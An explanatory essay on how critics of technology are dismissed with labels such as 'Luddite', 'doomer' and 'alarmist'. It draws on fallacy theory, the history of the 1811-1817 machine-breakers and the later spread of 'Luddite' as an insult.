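# Labeling technology critics as doomers, Luddites and alarmists

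## What a dismissive label is

People who warn that a new technology will do harm are often given a dismissive label. The best known in English is "Luddite", after the textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1817. "Alarmist" and "prophet of doom" are used similarly, and the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) has added "doomer", for someone who supposedly expects disaster from AI, and "decel", short for "decelerationist", for someone who wants to slow its development.

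"Doomer", "Luddite" and "alarmist" can each serve as a dismissive label. Such a label describes the person or group giving a warning and implies that nobody needs to examine the warning. A warning is a claim that a technology will or may cause a stated harm, usually with a reason and a proposed remedy.

### The parts of a warning

A full warning has four parts: the harm, how it would come about, how likely it is, and what to do about it. The first three match a standard definition from risk analysis, in which risk is a "set of triplets", each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981, *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*). The remedy is a separate question, because someone can accept the first three parts and still think the proposed remedy is too burdensome.

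In an invented example, a company that runs ten waterworks plans to let software set the chlorine dose and to send the night staff home. One of its engineers objects that if a chlorine sensor fails and reads too low, the software will keep adding chlorine, and by morning a town could be drinking water that makes people ill. She expects the sensor at each plant to fail about once every two years, or about five failures a year across the company. She guesses that one failure in ten would raise the dose overnight without anyone noticing, which comes to about one unnoticed overdose every two years. She asks the company to keep the night staff until every plant has a second sensor.

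Her manager can answer her on any of the four parts. He might show that the highest dose the water could reach tastes foul but harms no one, or that the pump cannot deliver more than a safe dose however long it runs, so a failed sensor would do no harm. Maintenance records might show one failure per sensor every ten years, which by her own reasoning means one bad night a decade. Or he might accept all of this and argue that an alarm on an engineer's phone could replace a night shift for far less money. She can check any of these replies, and she may turn out to be wrong.

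A reporter covering the dispute could neutrally describe her as an engineer at the company who opposes the change. Readers would learn her position and would still have to find out whether she is right.

Now suppose the manager tells the board that the Luddites in maintenance are at it again. The board learns his opinion of her but nothing about the sensor, the pump, the failure rate or the price of a second sensor. She has no figure to dispute, because his only claim is about her. If he produced the maintenance records and also called her a Luddite, the records would still count as evidence, and the insult would add nothing to them.

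### Arguments against the person

Logicians call a reply *ad hominem*, Latin for "to the person", when it addresses a speaker's character, motives or circumstances instead of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Fallacies* describes several forms. In the abusive form, someone rejects a view because of an unfavorable trait in the person who holds it. In the encyclopedia's example, opponents reject a plan for some wetlands because the police once arrested its author for hunting without a license, though the plan may still be very good.

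In the circumstantial form, the person replying claims that the speaker holds a view because she benefits from it, and that the evidence has little to do with it. The manager argues this way if he points out that the engineer would lose her night-shift pay. She might, but the sensor would fail just as often. In the *tu quoque* ("you too") form, the person replying cites the speaker's own conduct, such as the engineer letting software run the heating in her house. According to the encyclopedia, scholars now accept that people sometimes use such arguments fairly, so recognizing the form is not enough to show that an argument is unfair.

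Poisoning the well, unlike the other forms, means discrediting a speaker in advance, so that the audience discounts whatever the speaker says next. The phrase comes from an 1864 quarrel between the writer Charles Kingsley and John Henry Newman, a convert to Catholicism. Kingsley had accused Newman of teaching that Catholic clergy need not value truth for its own sake. When Newman denied it, Kingsley said he would doubt every word Newman wrote from then on, because Catholic moralists permitted equivocation.

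Newman, in *Mr. Kingsley's Method of Disputation*, called this an attempt "to poison the wells" and argued that a better defense would only make him look worse. Kingsley could attribute a convincing argument to skill in logic, calm to smooth hypocrisy, and warmth to acting. Newman compared himself to a sane man locked in an asylum by mistake. When the man pleaded his case to some visitors, they remarked only on how naturally he talked.

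The philosopher Douglas Walton (2006), in *Poisoning the Well*, analyzed this tactic as a way to silence an opponent. It violates her right to put forward arguments on an issue that both sides have agreed to discuss. A label is an easy way to do this. Once the board thinks of the maintenance department as Luddites, it gives the engineer's next memo less weight, even if the memo concerns a different machine, and it sees her persistence as further proof that the label fits. The label also applies to her colleagues who have not yet spoken.

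Dismissing critics with a label is less clearly a fallacy than textbooks suggest. The philosopher David Hitchcock points out in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* that for most of the phrase's history, to argue *ad hominem* meant to draw conclusions from what an opponent had already conceded, which is a respectable way to argue. Logic textbooks began using the phrase for personal attacks, and condemning them as fallacies, only in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Hitchcock argues that a fallacy is a mistake in reasoning, and that many personal attacks contain no reasoning.

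In one of Hitchcock's examples, from the Canadian House of Commons in 1970, Prime Minister Trudeau said that a government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees, who had bought the plane for the government, replied that it could make the flight with the proper stops. Trudeau answered that it would not need to stop if Hees came along and breathed into the tank. In Hitchcock's reading, Trudeau joked about Hees's drinking to avoid admitting that Hees was right, not to prove him wrong.

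People often use these labels without making an argument. A manager who calls an engineer a "Luddite" for warning about a high failure rate has seldom reasoned from her character to the conclusion that the rate is lower, so a search for the faulty step in his logic may find none. The problem is that she raised a point and did not get an answer.

### Bentham and the 1937 list

The idea that a single word can stand in for an argument is old. Aristotle listed begging the question, or assuming the point in dispute, as a fallacy. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham added that people beg the question most effectively, and with the least risk of detection, by choosing a single word. He called such words "question-begging appellatives" in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), a study of bad political arguments that an editor assembled from his unfinished papers.

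Bentham sorted words by the judgment they express. Neutral words, such as "desire" and "habit", name a thing without judging it. Eulogistic words, such as "industry" and "piety", also express approval, and dyslogistic words, such as "avarice", express disapproval. Someone who uses a dyslogistic word implies that the thing deserves disapproval, which is commonly the claim that needs proof. In a modern example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder assumes that the killing is unjustified, which is what the two sides dispute.

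The sentence "the Luddites in maintenance object to the software" states that some people object and presupposes that they do so out of hostility to machines. To contest that presupposition, the engineer has to stop discussing the software and talk about herself. Praise can also assume what needs to be shown. A newspaper that calls her a guardian of public safety hasn't addressed her concern about the sensor either.

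Bentham's main example was the word "innovation", which in his day suggested something both new and bad. Opponents of a reform could hardly condemn it while calling it an "improvement", so they called it an "innovation", which was plausible because an improvement is also new. "Innovation" has since become a compliment, and in disputes about technology, the disparaging labels now go mostly to people who resist the new thing.

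Bentham called the horror of innovation a disease and described the minds it afflicts as "eagle-eyed to future contingent evils" and blind to existing ones, which is close to what people now mean by "alarmist". He considered the cry of "Innovation!" a fallacy because the people who raised it named no specific harm that the measure was likely to cause. If they had, they would have been making an argument that needed an answer. By that test, the engineer has made an argument, but a colleague who says only that nobody should trust software has not made much of one.

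In another chapter Bentham listed six personal attacks common in Parliament: accusations of bad design, bad character, bad motive, inconsistency and suspicious connections, and the complaint that a man shares a name with people who once did harm. All of them, he wrote, "draw aside attention from the measure to the man". He objected that they work nearly as well against the best proposal as against the worst, since any large assembly has good and bad people on both sides. He added that a listener who gives in to them hands power to the people he distrusts, because a bad man can make him reject a good measure just by supporting it.

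Bentham's complaint about a shared name fits "Luddite" closely, since the engineer at the waterworks is called one but has not broken any machines. Bentham was answering an English argument against relief for Catholics, which held that because earlier Catholics had burned people who differed from them in religion, living Catholics would do so if they could. He replied that a common name is at best a sign of a common interest and does not create one.

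A century later, the Institute for Propaganda Analysis presented the same analysis in the United States. Its *How to Detect Propaganda* (1937) listed seven common devices of persuasion, starting with "name calling". According to Sproule (2001), a historian of propaganda, the list appeared that November as an unsigned article in the second issue of the Institute's bulletin and gained wide national attention.

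The Institute defined name-calling as "a device to make us form a judgment without examining the evidence" on which the judgment should rest. It focused on how the propagandist exploits the audience's hatred and fear, whereas Bentham had focused on the sentence itself. Its historical example was "heretic", a name applied to Copernicus and Galileo, though it conceded that some heresies were bad. It listed "red", "economic royalist", "rabble-rouser" and "utopian" among the bad names then current. Bentham had also discussed "utopian".

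The Institute noted that both camps used bad names. The Hearst newspapers applied them to communists and socialists, and the *Daily Worker* applied them to conservatives. In the AI debate, critics of the industry likewise use "booster" as a bad name for someone who promotes AI and plays down its harms. The Institute also described a companion device, "glittering generalities", which uses "virtue words" such as "progress" to win approval without evidence.

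### What each word charges

Dismissive labels accuse people of different things. The table sorts the common labels by accusation and states what someone using each label would have to show for the accusation to bear on the warning itself.

| Charge | Words | What the word implies | What would bear on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance or backwardness | Luddite | The speaker does not understand the technology or cannot adapt to it | An error in the account of how the harm would come about |
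| Excess emotion | Hysterical, alarmist | The speaker exaggerates a danger and spreads needless fear | A smaller harm, or a lower likelihood |
| Failed prophecy | Prophet of doom, doomsayer, doomster | The speaker predicts catastrophe out of habit | Earlier predictions that failed through the same error |
| Temperament | Doomer | The speaker expects the worst by disposition | A flaw in the reasons behind the estimate |
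| Obstruction | Decel | The speaker wants to hold technology back | A cost of delay greater than the harm it would prevent |
| Bad faith | Hoax | The speaker knows the danger is false, or invented it | Proof of the fabrication |

Some of these labels are closer to arguments than others. "Alarmist" at least implies that the danger is smaller than the person warning of it claims, and whoever uses the word can go on to say how much smaller. "Decel" concerns the proposed remedy, not the danger. "Doomer" has the least to do with the warning, since a gloomy person can still count sensor failures accurately. Unlike the others, "hoax" describes the warning itself and accuses whoever gives it of lying. Evidence can support or refute that accusation.

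People now apply "Luddite" to anyone who seems to oppose a technology, including people who understand it very well, and they disagree about how pessimistic a person has to be to count as a doomer. The meaning of either label therefore depends on how the speaker is using it, which a dictionary will not always settle.

### Four questions for any case

Four questions help to bring a dispute of this kind back to its subject.

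The original wording of a warning matters, including how likely the speaker thought the harm was and by when. Critics often answer a stronger claim than the one the speaker made. For example, the engineer predicted one bad night in two years at one of ten plants, but a critic might respond as if she had said that software would poison the country.

The person who applies a dismissive label may have a stake in the dispute, such as money, office or professional standing. That stake can help explain why they labeled the critic instead of answering the warning, but it cannot show that the warning was right. Inferring that would turn the circumstantial *ad hominem* against the person who applied the label, since a manager who stands to save a night shift's wages may still be correct about the pump.

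People who dismiss a warning with a label have sometimes also answered part of it. They may have addressed how likely the harm is, for example, but not the proposed remedy. They should get credit for that in a fair account, which should also specify which part of the warning went unanswered.

**What did later evidence show?** This is often the hardest question to answer. Even if the engineer's estimate is exactly right, there is about a 60% chance that the first year will pass without a bad night. If the company takes her advice and keeps the night staff, even ten years without a bad night won't show whether she was right about the software. Counting sensor failures or testing the pump would give better evidence than nobody falling ill.

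## The Luddites and the case made against them, 1811 to 1817

Unlike the engineer at the waterworks, who only raised an objection, the original Luddites broke machines at night and threatened to burn down houses, and in Yorkshire some of them killed a mill owner. They and other textile workers also warned that employers were using certain machines to cut pay, turn out bad goods and do away with skilled work. An opponent could truthfully call the Luddites criminals without answering that warning.

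The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811, resumed there in November, and spread early in 1812 to Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire. Britain had been at war with France for most of the previous two decades, exports had collapsed, and bread was expensive. The worst of the attacks were over by early 1813, though men smashed lace machines at Loughborough as late as 1816.

### Ned Ludd

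The machine-breakers first used "Luddite" as a name for themselves, and only later did it come to mean anyone who dislikes technology. It refers to Ned Ludd, or Lud, who was probably imaginary. In the historian Randall's version of the story, he was a framework knitter's apprentice whose stockings came out too loose. When he was told to "square his needles", meaning adjust the mechanism of his knitting frame, he flattened it with a hammer. The story is traditionally dated to 1779, but the earliest known accounts appeared in 1811, and nobody has found independent evidence for them. In *The Luddites*, Russell (1906) still repeated a version in which Lud was a Leicestershire "imbecile" who broke his father's frames in a rage.

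Writing in Ludd's name does survive from the time. The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd* reproduces a notice of December 23, 1811. Its author promised death, "by order of King Lud", to anyone who informed on frame-breakers and to any constable who made inquiries. Anyone could sign as Ludd, so scattered bands could pass for one army, and the authorities had no Ludd to arrest.

### Stockings, woolen cloth and cotton

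The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire made stockings on an old machine, the hand-powered knitting frame. It was already in use before 1663, when Charles II chartered a company to govern the trade. Many knitters rented their frames, and they took their orders from hosiers, the merchants who sold the finished goods.

They were angry about particular uses of the frame. In the Nottingham papers that Russell published, the most hated frames were wide ones for making "cut-ups", stockings that workers cut from a broad piece of knitted fabric and sewed up, instead of shaping each one on the frame in the traditional way. Cut-ups were cheap, and according to *Luddites and Luddism* (Binfield, 2004), they were often flimsy or lost their shape. At Kimberley, near Nottingham, men destroyed some frames because the person who kept them had allegedly been teaching people to knit without binding them as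 apprentices.

In a letter from Nottingham in February 1812, the magistrate Robert Baker explained how the trouble had started. He wrote that before the attacks, a fifth of the frame workers in many places had no work, which allowed some hosiers to pay less for certain kinds of work. Hosiers who still paid the old rates were undersold in London and made new arrangements that left the whole workforce discontented, just as grain ran short. Men then went out in disguise to break the underpaying hosiers' frames and any frame wider than the old ones. The letter appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a collection of documents from the period.

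According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, John Smith, a member of Parliament for Nottingham, told the Commons of another grievance. He said some employers paid in cloth, shoes or food at inflated values, so a man who had earned twenty shillings in a week might receive only fifteen shillings' worth. He had never seen so much misery, he said, as on his last visit to the town.

In Yorkshire, machines were replacing people outright. The croppers were highly skilled men who finished woolen cloth by trimming its raised surface with heavy hand shears, and a shearing frame did the same job with much less labor. Another machine, the gig mill, raised the surface before trimming. In 1809 Parliament repealed an old statute that had prohibited gig mills. In March 1812 a servant at Linthwaite, near Huddersfield, swore that thirty or more men with blackened faces had come to his master's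 house at night, asked for guns, and broken ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine. Their leader threatened to blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery set up.

In Lancashire, steam-powered looms in factories threatened the cotton weavers who worked hand looms at home. In the spring of 1812 crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton. Weavers had tried Parliament first, but in 1808 it rejected a bill to guarantee them a minimum wage. Soon afterward the weavers and other inhabitants of Royton, near Manchester, published a statement that did not mention machines. In it they blamed the war for their distress, advised fellow workers to keep to lawful methods, and complained that people had misrepresented them as enemies of their king and country.

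### Charters, letters and petitions

The framework knitters mostly wanted old rules enforced. Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, traces their case to the 1663 charter, which allowed the trade's company to inspect goods, license apprentices and prosecute people who sold substandard work or undercut prices. The company still used these powers, and in 1808 it won a case against a man who had set up shop without being a member. The knitters went much further in a declaration of January 1, 1812, which treated the charter as overriding an act of Parliament against frame-breaking.

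The Yorkshire croppers had no charter, and some Yorkshire Luddites wrote like revolutionaries. One leaflet from early 1812 called on the public to come forward with arms and bring down the king, his son, their ministers and "all Nobles and Tyrants".

Some threatening letters contained precise demands. One writer, who signed himself "Joe Firebrand", objected to two kinds of cheap fabric that three Nottinghamshire men were making. He gave them fourteen days to finish the work on their frames and stop. If they refused, he wrote, he would set fire to their houses, and if their children died, they could blame their own obstinacy.

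The machine-breakers were also selective about what they destroyed. Baker reported that they had seldom touched other property, despite plenty of chances, and that someone carefully sent back some cloth the day after one raid. A secret committee of the Commons, which had no sympathy for them, reported in July 1812 that the rioters in Yorkshire, Lancashire and Cheshire broke machinery and seized arms but in most instances left everything else alone (Hansard, *Commons Chamber*).

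There were exceptions. In January 1812 masked men entered the house of George Ball, a framework knitter at Lenton, hit him and broke five frames. His workmen signed a statement that all five frames had been working at the full price and that they had no complaint against Ball or the hosier. The workmen may have wanted to please the hosier, who was putting up most of the reward money, but Baker too admitted that he could find no motive for some of the attacks.

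### "Deluded men"

The government faced a real emergency. By early December 1811 it had sent 900 cavalry and 1,000 infantry to Nottinghamshire, and few witnesses dared to come forward. Estimates of the damage vary. Richard Ryder, the home secretary, spoke in mid-February 1812 of nearly 1,000 broken frames, while Russell quotes a count of 624 at the end of that month.

On February 14, 1812, Ryder asked the Commons to make frame-breaking punishable by death. The existing penalty was fourteen years' transportation to a penal colony. He explained the trouble in economic terms, saying that a boom in exports to South America had drawn extra workers and frames into the trade and then failed. He declined to discuss the disputes between masters and workmen because "it could answer no good purpose".

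Another member moved for a committee to inquire into the riots. Spencer Perceval, the prime minister, saw no use in one. He asked whether a committee could reopen the markets of Europe if a decline in trade was the cause. He also thought masters and workmen were the best judges of their own interests when it came to payment in goods. The House rejected the inquiry by 40 votes to 15.

Three days later Sir Samuel Romilly, who campaigned to reduce the number of hanging offenses, objected that the House "actually knew little or nothing" about the subject. Nobody could tell him whether the men were rioting over ill-treatment or against labor-saving machines. Romilly and others pointed out that no one had yet been prosecuted under the existing law, and that witnesses would be even less willing to speak if a man's life depended on it. Charles Bathurst replied that the country's peace would be "cheaply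 purchased by the forfeiture of a few lives". Hansard's *Frame Work Bill* records that the bill passed its second reading by 94 to 17.

Some members described the frame-breakers as confused, calling them "deluded men" or "misled people". Perceval thought that "more designing individuals" had deluded them, but Baker had looked for outside organizers and found no evidence of any. Other members described them as wicked. Ryder spoke of "malice and revenge", and in the final debate, in Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for February 20, a supporter of the bill inferred a "premeditated plan of systematic aggression" from the secrecy of the raids. In July the Lord Lieutenant of the West Riding wrote to the new home secretary of an "abominable banditti", in a letter reprinted in Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*. A member was still using the word in June 1817, when he told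 the Commons that the Luddites were banditti "who lived by plunder", according to Hansard, although the secret committee had found that they mostly left other property alone.

The Lord Chancellor came closer to making an argument when he told the Lords that the men had a "mistaken notion" of their own interests, because improvements in machinery worked to their advantage. The Earl of Lauderdale opposed the hanging bill but agreed with him on this. He said nothing was more certain than that every improvement in machinery benefited the people employed in that manufacture, since it very soon created a greater demand for labor. Anyone could check this claim about machines and wages, including how soon the benefit arrived.

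Someone calling himself "An Old Weaver" made the same case more fully in a Manchester handbill of March 1812. He argued that colliers gained because steam engines needed coal, and that cheap cloth sold abroad paid for imported food. He claimed that spinning machines had quadrupled the number of spinners and weavers and let small children earn their keep. He compared the rioters to ferrymen who had rioted when a new bridge over the Thames spared thousands of people the trouble and cost of the crossing. He admitted that a man might lose work here and there, but asked, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?" This was a proper reply to part of the warning, since he disputed the size of the harm while conceding that it existed, but he offered the losers nothing.

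Lord Byron, whose family seat was in Nottinghamshire, gave his first speech in the Lords against the bill on February 27. In a letter to a fellow peer two days earlier, quoted in King's Collections' *Britannia*, he wrote that he feared seeming "half a frame-breaker myself". He did not excuse the violence, and said that forty frames had been broken the night before he left the county. But he thought only absolute want could have driven a once honest and industrious people to it. He said that one new kind of frame let one man do the work of many, but made cloth so poor that the trade called it "spider work". He blamed the war above all, and thought that in better times such frames might have profited the master without harming the workman.

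Byron also objected to the names the Luddites were called. The Lords called these men a mob, he said, but the same mob worked their fields, served in their houses and manned their navy, and "a mob too often speaks the sentiments of the people". He wanted an inquiry before anyone was hanged. According to Hansard, the opposition lost a motion to adjourn by 32 votes to 17.

The Frame Breaking Act became law on March 20, 1812. It imposed the death penalty for destroying a stocking or lace frame, or for breaking into a building to do so, and was to expire in March 1814. Its preamble described the earlier law as ineffectual. Also in March 1812, according to The Victorian Web, a Nottingham court sentenced seven Luddites to transportation.

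Meanwhile the framework knitters were still seeking help from Parliament. Gravenor Henson led a committee that lobbied for more than five months for a bill against frauds and abuses in the trade, according to Luddite Bicentenary's *The Framework-knitters Bill is rejected by the House of Lords* (2012). A Commons select committee heard both sides and agreed that the workmen suffered "considerable inconveniences" and various deductions from their pay. After hearing the hosiers, however, it recommended dropping several clauses on hosiery, because trade should as far as possible "find its own level", as Luddite Bicentenary's *The second Parliamentary report into the Framework-knitters petitions is released* (2012) summarizes. The Lords rejected the bill on July 24. Lauderdale, who had opposed the hangings, led the attack on it and objected to any interference in bargains between masters and workmen,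 including a minimum wage.

The select committee deserves some credit. It examined witnesses, accepted that the harm was real and gave a reason for rejecting much of the remedy, though the knitters could have disputed that reason.

### Horsfall's murder and the York trials

Yorkshire was more violent than Nottinghamshire. In April 1812 about 150 men attacked William Cartwright's mill at Rawfolds, near Huddersfield. Cartwright and a few soldiers held the mill and killed two of the attackers. On April 28 four men waited beside a public road and shot William Horsfall, another mill owner, in daylight. Horsfall had reportedly said he would ride up to his saddle in Luddite blood.

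People who might have testified against the Luddites had good reason to keep quiet. By the summer the secret committee was describing nighttime drills, the seizure of nearly all the guns around Huddersfield, and an oath to hunt down and kill traitors. In July a Huddersfield man wrote to the politician Samuel Whitbread that Luddites had accused his parish clerk of betraying them, raided the clerk's house and shot him, according to Bedfordshire Archives' *William Keeling, Huddersfield, to Samuel Whitbread II*.

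The government charged more than sixty men and tried them before a special commission at York in January 1813. Some had no connection with the Luddites, and about thirty went free. The authorities hanged seventeen, according to The National Archives, and transported others. Three of the seventeen were hanged for Horsfall's murder after a fourth man in the ambush informed on them. Prosecutors made little use of the 1812 Act, since it covered only hosiery and lace and they had other capital laws to use.

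### Bargaining or rebellion

For a long time, the usual verdict was that the Luddites' campaign had been pointless. Russell felt sorry for them and admired their loyalty to one another, but he called frame-breaking a "strange and pitiful madness". He argued that by ruining their masters, they destroyed their own means of living.

The historian Eric Hobsbawm rejected this view in 1952 and described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". Textile workers were scattered across many villages, which made a large strike almost impossible to organize. Frames were valuable, easy to reach and hard to guard, so workers could put pressure on an employer by breaking them or threatening to. This also made it harder for cheaper workers to take over the job. On this account, the men need not have hated machines.

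E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), took the Luddites' politics more seriously. He saw them as defending customs and laws that had protected skilled workers, just as Parliament was abandoning those protections in favor of free markets. He also believed that Luddism in the north came close to insurrection. Binfield suggests that scholars such as Thompson paid most attention to the directly threatening letters, perhaps because these seemed more distinctively Luddite than the knitters' legalistic declarations.

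Hobsbawm's phrase fits Nottinghamshire well, at least until the middle of 1812. The targets there were usually employers who had cut prices, and "Joe Firebrand" set out terms and a deadline as a negotiator would, although he also threatened children. The phrase fits Yorkshire badly, because Luddites there shot a man dead on the road and stockpiled guns, which makes little sense as bargaining over wages. It is harder to say how near the north came to revolt. The secret committee admitted that it did not know what the rioters ultimately wanted, and one of its members complained that it had worked entirely from government papers and had refused to call witnesses.

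The warning could have been sound or unsound under any of these interpretations, because Horsfall's killers could have been right about shearing frames despite their violence, and the weavers of Royton could have been wrong about the war even though they were peaceable.

### What happened to the weavers

The best evidence on the warning concerns the cotton handloom weavers. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) compared their earnings with those of building laborers, who did not compete with the power loom.

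| Period | Weavers' earnings compared with building laborers' |
|---|---|
| About 1770 | Similar |
| Late 1780s and early 1790s | Similar, but variable |
| Late 1790s to mid-1810s | Higher, at best two or three times as much |
| After 1815 | Falling, with a collapse in the 1820s |
| Mid-nineteenth century | A quarter to a third |

Earlier machines had created the good years. When factories began spinning cotton in the 1780s, yarn became cheap and plentiful, and manufacturers needed many more people to weave it. By the 1810s Britain had close to a quarter of a million handloom weavers. The "Old Weaver" was therefore right that spinning machinery had helped weavers, but he left out the women who had spun by hand at home. According to Allen, they lost their work on a scale that no earlier technology had caused.

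High pay then gave manufacturers a reason to replace weavers. The power loom William Horrocks patented in 1803 sent its shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, allowing for stoppages, while a good hand weaver managed about 65. It could still compete because factories ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and paid the women who operated it less than handloom weavers earned. A new machine for treating the thread with flour paste also let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms. Allen calculates that a loom run this way could earn a normal profit at 36 to 38 passes a minute, but would have needed about 64 if weavers had earned only a laborer's wage, because cloth would have been cheaper.

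When Lancashire's machine-breakers attacked the power loom in 1812, it was still slow and only a few firms owned it. Most of the harm to handloom weavers came later, as engineers raised the loom's speed to about 100 passes of the shuttle a minute by 1836 and 200 by 1860. Cloth prices fell, and the weavers' earnings fell with them to bare subsistence.

Where Allen calculates earnings from cloth prices, he assumes a good male weaver in full-time work. His figures can therefore look comfortable in years when many weavers were short of work, which may explain why the people of Royton described such distress in the middle of a golden age. Earnings began to fall after 1815, when power looms were still uncommon, so the looms can hardly explain all of the first drop. The later collapse is much easier to attribute to them.

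In the long run, the Lord Chancellor's optimism about machinery proved justified for the country as a whole. The economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) agree in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that wages and living standards have certainly improved since the Industrial Revolution and that technology created new jobs. But they point out that a smaller number of power-loom workers, on lower pay and in dangerous conditions, displaced the skilled weavers, who had few other options. They also quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, who wrote in 2015 that, by many estimates, laborers' wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity growth.

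Lauderdale's claim that every improvement helped the people employed in the trade, and within a very short time, was false for the handloom weavers. By 1850 their trade paid a fraction of a building laborer's wage, and a weaver who was twenty-five when the York trials opened would have been over sixty.

The Nottinghamshire dispute was mainly about pay and quality on machines that everyone already used, so what happened to the weavers does not settle it. The knitters were describing present conditions, and the select committee that heard them agreed that they were losing part of their pay.

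## How "Luddite" became an insult and was taken back

For more than a century after 1817, "Luddite" was a rare word, and people who used it nearly always meant the machine-breakers. The modern meaning, someone who opposes new technology in general, appeared around the middle of the twentieth century.

### From 1817 to the atomic age

The word-history site Wordorigins searched old newspapers for its entry *Luddite* (2025). The earliest general use it found is in a column by George Sokolsky in the *Houston Chronicle* of February 15, 1947. "I'm not suggesting that we assume a Luddite attitude toward atomic energy", Sokolsky wrote, before asking for more regard for the social consequences of new devices. He was urging caution about a technology while denying that he was a Luddite, and he evidently expected readers to recognize the word as a charge. The general sense was therefore probably already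 in use, and someone may still find an older example. The dictionary etymologies that Quword's *Luddite* reprints date the modern sense later, to the 1960s.

In October 1947 the *Washington Post* compared the head of the musicians' union, who was fighting phonographs and jukeboxes, to the Luddites. The writer still thought readers needed reminding who the Luddites were, and said that machines had thrown them out of work and "reduced them to destitution". By 1956 a Labour spokesman was assuring Parliament that organized workers were not wedded to a "Luddite philosophy".

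Wordorigins reports that use of the word rose 300-fold between 1960 and 2000 in Google's collection of scanned books, though it warns that the collection is full of errors and that only the trend is likely to be right. It attributes the change partly to computers. Computers may explain the later growth, but the examples from 1947 are about atomic energy and recorded music.

The journalist Brian Merchant dates the insult much earlier. In NPR's *Get with the times*, a June 2026 radio piece, he said that prosecutors portrayed the Luddites as backward "from day one" and that elites and business interests very quickly found the word useful. In National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally*, he said the derogatory meaning stuck because the Luddites lost and the state had influence over many newspapers.

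Merchant is right that contempt for the Luddites themselves began at once, since members of Parliament were calling them deluded men and banditti within a few years. But the evidence of people using "Luddite" as an insult for others starts in the 1940s. The word is not common in Victorian print, which suggests that Victorian businessmen did not routinely call their critics Luddites.

The historian David Noble's account fits better, although he too thought the word became an insult early. Donnelly (1986), in *Luddites Past and Present*, quotes him as writing that "we have inherited the views of those who opposed machine breaking". On that account, the hostile portrait of 1812 survived in books, and people revived it when they wanted a name for opponents of nuclear weapons, automation and the computer.

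### Snow and Pynchon

In 1959 the English physicist and novelist C. P. Snow gave *The Two Cultures*, a lecture on the gap between scientists and literary people. He claimed that Western intellectuals outside science had never "tried, wanted, or been able to understand the industrial revolution", and he called literary intellectuals in particular "natural Luddites".

The people Snow meant had not broken machines or lost their trades to them. By calling them "natural" Luddites, he also made the charge about temperament, so anything a novelist said against factories could be attributed to a novelist's disposition. Snow also made the historical claim that the educated classes either failed to notice industrialization or disliked what they saw. Whether or not that is true, the original Luddites are an odd comparison, because they were among the first to notice it.

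The American novelist Thomas Pynchon (1984) answered Snow in *Is It O.K. to Be a Luddite?*, published in the *New York Times Book Review* twenty-five years after Snow's lecture. He called Snow's use of "Luddite" "clearly polemical" because it implied an irrational fear and hatred of science. He also thought the word let people like Snow call their opponents both reactionary and anti-capitalist.

Pynchon pointed out that the stocking frame dated from 1589. He argued that people who had lived with a machine for over two centuries were unlikely to feel simple horror at it and more likely to resent who owned it and how many workers it displaced. He was right that the machine was old, but his history is loose, because the framework knitters earned their living on the frame.

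He wrote that people still applied the word with contempt to anyone with doubts about technology, "especially the nuclear kind". He did not expect computers to provoke much hostility, since writers were rushing to buy word processors. He predicted that the next great challenge would come when research in artificial intelligence, molecular biology and robotics converged, and he called this something for "all good Luddites" to look forward to.

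By then the word could mean almost anything. Donnelly, writing in a journal of labor history, collected uses from the previous dozen years, including these:

| Year | Who used the word | Of whom | What they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | *Time* magazine | Printers in Washington | Damaged presses in a dispute over new technology |
| 1975 | Harold Wilson, British prime minister | Both sides in a car-industry dispute | Opposed innovation, as Donnelly reads the remark |
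| 1983 | *Discover* magazine | Opponents of genetic engineering | Sued, or threatened to |
| 1984 | Toronto *Globe and Mail* | Arthur Scargill, miners' leader | Led a strike against pit closures |
| 1984 | Northrop Frye, literary critic | Himself | Disliked computers |

Only the printers had broken any machines. Donnelly concluded that "Luddite" had become "a non-specific term of opprobrium", and he asked historians to keep it for the events of 1811 to 1817. Frye's remark shows another reason that was unlikely to happen, which is that people had begun to call themselves Luddites as a mild joke about having trouble with gadgets.

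### The "Luddite fallacy"

Economists gave the name "Luddite fallacy" to the argument that when machines let fewer people do the same work, the people they replace will stay unemployed, so technical progress must keep reducing the number of jobs.

Those who call this a mistake say it assumes that there is a fixed amount of work to share out. Angry Bear, an economics blog, retells an example from the Victorian economist David Schloss. A man who made washers on a machine felt guilty about his output because he thought he was taking another man's work. Schloss replied that cheaper washers would sell in greater numbers, so there would be more to make.

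Suppose a hundred people make 100,000 washers a day, and a machine doubles what each of them can make. If customers still want 100,000, fifty people lose their jobs, but if the price falls and customers want 200,000, everyone stays. If they want 150,000, seventy-five people stay, and any money customers save on washers can go to something else, which somebody has to make. Robert Skidelsky, a historian of economics, summarizes the optimists' conclusion in Project Syndicate (2014) as some temporary unemployment in the trades that are changing, followed by full employment at higher wages.

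Each step depends on conditions that may not hold. Customers may not want many more washers, even at a much lower price. They may spend what they save on things that machines also make. The twenty-five people who leave may be too old to learn another trade or may live too far from the new jobs, in which case their "temporary" loss of work could last the rest of their lives.

Wages can fall even if everyone finds work. David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the Luddites' time, was at first optimistic about machinery but later decided that workers' belief that it often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error". Skidelsky explains the pessimistic case in the World Economic Forum's *Death to machines?* (2014). If a machine costing $5 an hour does the work of a person paid $10, employers will keep replacing people until wages drop to $5. If the machine's cost later fell to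 $1, a person competing directly with it might not earn enough to eat.

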